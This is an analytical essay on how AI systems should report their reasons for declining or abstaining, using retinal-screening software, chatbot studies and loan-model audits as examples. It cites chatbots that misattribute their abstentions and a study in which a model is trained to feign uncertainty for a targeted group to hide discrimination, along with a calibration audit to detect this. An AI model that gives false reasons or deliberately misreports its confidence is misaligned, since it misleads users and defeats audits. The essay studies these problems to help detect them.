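OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, says that they should express uncertainty, and that they should ask a clarifying question when a request is too unclear. It also ranks possible outcomes, placing "no answer" below a hedged right answer and above a hedged wrong one. The ranking does not distinguish between reasons for giving no answer.

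Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should be open about not helping but doesn't have to give its reasons. Withholding the reason makes sense for a harmful request, where an explanation might help the user get around the refusal. It is less useful when the user has forgotten to attach a file. The constitution also says it is fine for Claude to report that it can't see a way to do a task as specified. It does not say that Claude should label every abstention as a problem with the input or a limit of the model.

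Some failures are technical faults rather than decisions by the model. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark with eight kinds of situation in which an AI agent should decline, doesn't count failed logins, exceeded usage limits and similar faults as abstentions, but it does count asking which patient the user means. A system that reports reasons also needs to distinguish faults from abstentions, so that a clinic doesn't retake a photograph when the problem is that the server is down.

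### Arguments for stating the reason

The most direct benefit of stating the reason is that people can choose the right remedy. For example, IDx-DR's feedback is meant to help an operator change something before trying again, though the trial didn't compare attempts with and without the feedback.

Opponents can reply that people need the remedy, not the reason. In Bohus and Rudnicky's telephone experiment, callers benefited from a better-chosen response without learning what had gone wrong. But giving only the remedy works only if the system knows which remedies are available. "Use eye drops" is useless in a clinic that has none. A nurse who knows that small pupils spoiled the photograph could instead darken the room and wait. The reason also has to be right often enough to justify acting on it, and how often depends on the consequences of a wrong remedy.

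Stating the reason also helps with auditing, because a manager who sees many rejections for poor lighting can fix the lamps. The FDA's summary of the IDx-DR trial shows how unclear the numbers can be without a consistent record. It first reports that 33 participants had an insufficient-quality result or no output from the program, and that the reading centre could not grade another 40. Later it gives these numbers as 38 and 35. Both pairs add up to 73, so the summary effectively moves five people from the reading centre's failures to the program's. A reason code stored with each case should make such differences easy to resolve.

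An audit, however, needs only a stored record, not a message to the nurse. IDx-DR's server already logs information about every transaction. But if the reason is only in the log, nobody at the camera can challenge it while the patient is still there, so a faulty code could go unnoticed for months.

Stating reasons can also help divide the blame fairly between the operator and the vendor. The FDA's summary lists three risks of retinal software: false positives, false negatives and "operator failure to provide images that meet input quality specifications". It attributes false results to the algorithm or the software. It has no separate entry for good photographs that the quality gate wrongly rejects, so these might well be counted as operator failures. Such rejections are plausible, since ophthalmologists could grade most of the photographs that Verily's camera flagged for retaking.

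The best reply is that the reason also comes from the vendor's software, so it is hardly neutral evidence in a dispute with the vendor. For a fair judgement, the clinic would have to keep the rejected photograph and show it to an independent reader. The stated reason would still give that reader a specific claim to check.

### Arguments against

AI systems often give the wrong reason for declining. In the study by Ling and colleagues, chatbots attributed nearly all their abstentions to missing information, even though every question was answerable according to the answer key. Requiring such models to give a reason would produce many confident but false explanations.

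The difficulty of verifying reasons is a good objection to requiring AI systems to state every possible reason, but some reasons are much easier to verify than others. Ordinary software can detect that one of four photographs is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) presents a language model trained to abstain and then explain what is missing. In one example, a problem about how long varnish takes to dry gives no figures for either the old varnish or the new one. Users can confirm that the figures are missing by rereading the problem, but they can't check "this is too hard for me" in the same way. A rule could therefore begin with reasons that someone can confirm from the input.

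A rejection can also have more than one cause. To test IDx-DR's consistency, three operators photographed 24 people ten times each with two cameras. The program rejected 5 of the 240 sets, all from the same person. Something about this person's eyes probably contributed, but their other five sets passed, so the rejections must also have depended on how each set turned out. As stated reasons, "difficult eye" and "poor photograph" would each be partly right.

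A system can deal with this by giving more than one reason or listing remedies in the order to try them. For this person, trying again with eye drops and then making a referral would be sensible whichever cause mattered more.

A related objection is that a stated reason can sound more precise than it is. "Out of focus" sounds like a measurement, but it may be a classifier's best guess, and staff who believe it may stop looking for a cataract. *Interpretation, Learning, and Empathy as One Constraint* (2026) proposes a system in which every abstention must have one of three types and specify what is missing. For example, if a user asks about a document that nobody supplied, the system would name the missing evidence. This helps when the system can identify the cause, but when it can't, a rule requiring a type would push it to assign one without evidence. Allowing "not determined" avoids this.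 More careful wording also helps, since an image too blurred for one program can still be readable to a specialist.

The last objection is that vendors have an incentive to blame the input. IDx-DR missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy who received a result. If it had labelled 10 of those 25 "insufficient quality", its sensitivity among people with a result would have risen from 87.4% to 92.0% (173 of 188), while the share of participants with a result would have fallen only from 96.1% to 95.0%. Nothing suggests that the company did this, but a vendor could raise its reported sensitivity by relabelling hard cases as bad photographs. IDx-DR's test plan required operators to get four usable photographs from at least 80% of the people they photographed, and a vendor could relabel many hard cases and still meet a target of this kind.

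This incentive already exists wherever "ungradable" is the only way to decline, so a requirement to state the reason doesn't create it. Regulators could reduce it by having specialists read a random sample of the rejected photographs and publishing the results. Relabelling would also be less attractive if study guidelines required accuracy figures to include rejected patients.

Systems that read documents can have the same bias even if no one intends it. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a tax research tool that, when it abstains, displays a message that the available evidence is insufficient and can show the closest passages it found. The design is meant to leave an audit trail. But if the search missed a necessary document that is in the collection, the message is wrong about the collection. The passages give an analyst a chance to notice the error.

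### Invented uncertainty

An institution can also use abstention as a pretext. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. It calls their cases "uncertain" instead of rejecting them, then puts the applicants through a slow review or demands more paperwork, so that many give up. Regulators see fewer rejections and have less reason to suspect discrimination.

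The researchers showed that a company could train a model to report low confidence for a chosen group while still predicting correctly. They tested this on loan data, where the chosen group was people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted home improvement loans, about 2% of the cases. The model's overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after, so an audit of accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

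The proposed audit checks whether the model's confidence scores are calibrated. An auditor would run the model on a reference set, group the cases by confidence and look for a range in which the model is right much more often than its scores imply. The altered model was meant to report about 60% confidence for the targeted group, but it was right in 94% of those cases. In the loan test, the gap between accuracy and confidence in the affected range was 11 percentage points, presumably smaller than the gap for the targeted group because the range also included genuinely uncertain cases.

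The lender could cheat by sending the auditor false scores. To prevent this, the method uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that can confirm the scores came from a particular model without revealing how the model works. The proof took 0.42 seconds per loan application. For a larger model that estimates age from photographs of faces, the researchers estimated 333 seconds per photograph, so auditing 1,000 photographs one after another would take nearly four days.

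The audit can miss the problem if the reference set contains too few people from the targeted group. A model can also be poorly calibrated by accident, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a bad result as a reason to investigate, not as proof of misconduct. The audit checks only confidence scores, so it would not catch a lender that falsely claimed an applicant's documents were illegible, or one that set a higher confidence threshold for some applicants than for others. Catching the first would require an independent check of the documents, and catching the second would require access to the lender's rules for declining.

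A specific reason gives the applicant more to contest than "uncertain" does. Someone told that their payslip is illegible can send a new scan, and repeated rejections of clear scans would look suspicious. But the affected person may not know that an abstention was possible. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) points out that when AI fills in registry or intake forms, the person concerned never sees the field, the clerk sees a completed form, and the buyer sees only an improved average score. It recommends that developers disclose which fields let the model decline.

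### Four designs

Developers could handle the reason in at least four ways:

| Design | Example message | Works best when |
|---|---|---|
| Bare "declined" | "No result" | Every declined case has the same next step |
| Two reasons | "Photograph inadequate" or "case too hard" | The reasons are easy to tell apart and each has one remedy |
| Several codes | "Out of focus", "photograph missing", "unfamiliar finding", "software error" or "not determined" | Staff have several remedies and someone checks the codes |
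| Next step with evidence | "Use eye drops and retake. The lower half is too dark." | Staff have little training and the system knows what the clinic can do |

Showing only "declined" is the simplest design and avoids the risk of giving a false reason. It suited the Dutch mammography simulation, in which two radiologists read every uncertain examination. The message should still make clear that the system has given no verdict, because clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues may have taken a deferral to mean that a condition was absent.

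If the system gives one of two reasons for declining, a nurse can immediately choose between a retake and a referral. The recent change to mammography reports, which separated the need for more images from the need for old ones, follows the same idea. The design works poorly for photographs with both problems, and it has no category for a server failure. It also forces the system to choose a reason when it doesn't know which one applies, so it is poorly suited to chatbots that nearly always give missing information as the reason.

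Several codes solve these problems, and "not determined" can make the other codes more trustworthy by applying selective prediction to the reason itself. Suppose a program has to give a reason for each of 100 abstentions and gets 75 right. In 60 cases the cause is fairly clear and it gets 55 right. In the other 40 it is guessing and gets 20 right. If it uses "not determined" for those 40, the reasons it does give are right 92% of the time (55 of 60).

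But a vendor could then avoid the requirement by using "not determined" for everything. Thyroid pathologists face a similar temptation with AUS, so the Bethesda System recommends a maximum rate for it. Either limit could be met by guessing, so the vendor's codes would also need regular checks against retakes and specialist readings. This design therefore suits large screening programmes better than a single small practice.

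A recommended next step requires the least work from the person at the camera, and showing the evidence lets them notice a mistake. If the message says the lower half of the photograph is dark and the nurse can see that it isn't, the nurse has good reason to ignore the advice. To recommend a step, the developer has to know whether the clinic has eye drops, how far away the nearest specialist is, and how well each remedy works there. A recommendation may also need stronger proof of safety. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI describes outputs that direct someone to act as riskier than outputs that only inform, and developers need more evidence as the risk increases.

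A screening program could give the nurse and the auditor different outputs. It could show the nurse a next step with the evidence for it, and store the detailed codes, including "not determined", with the photograph for the auditor.
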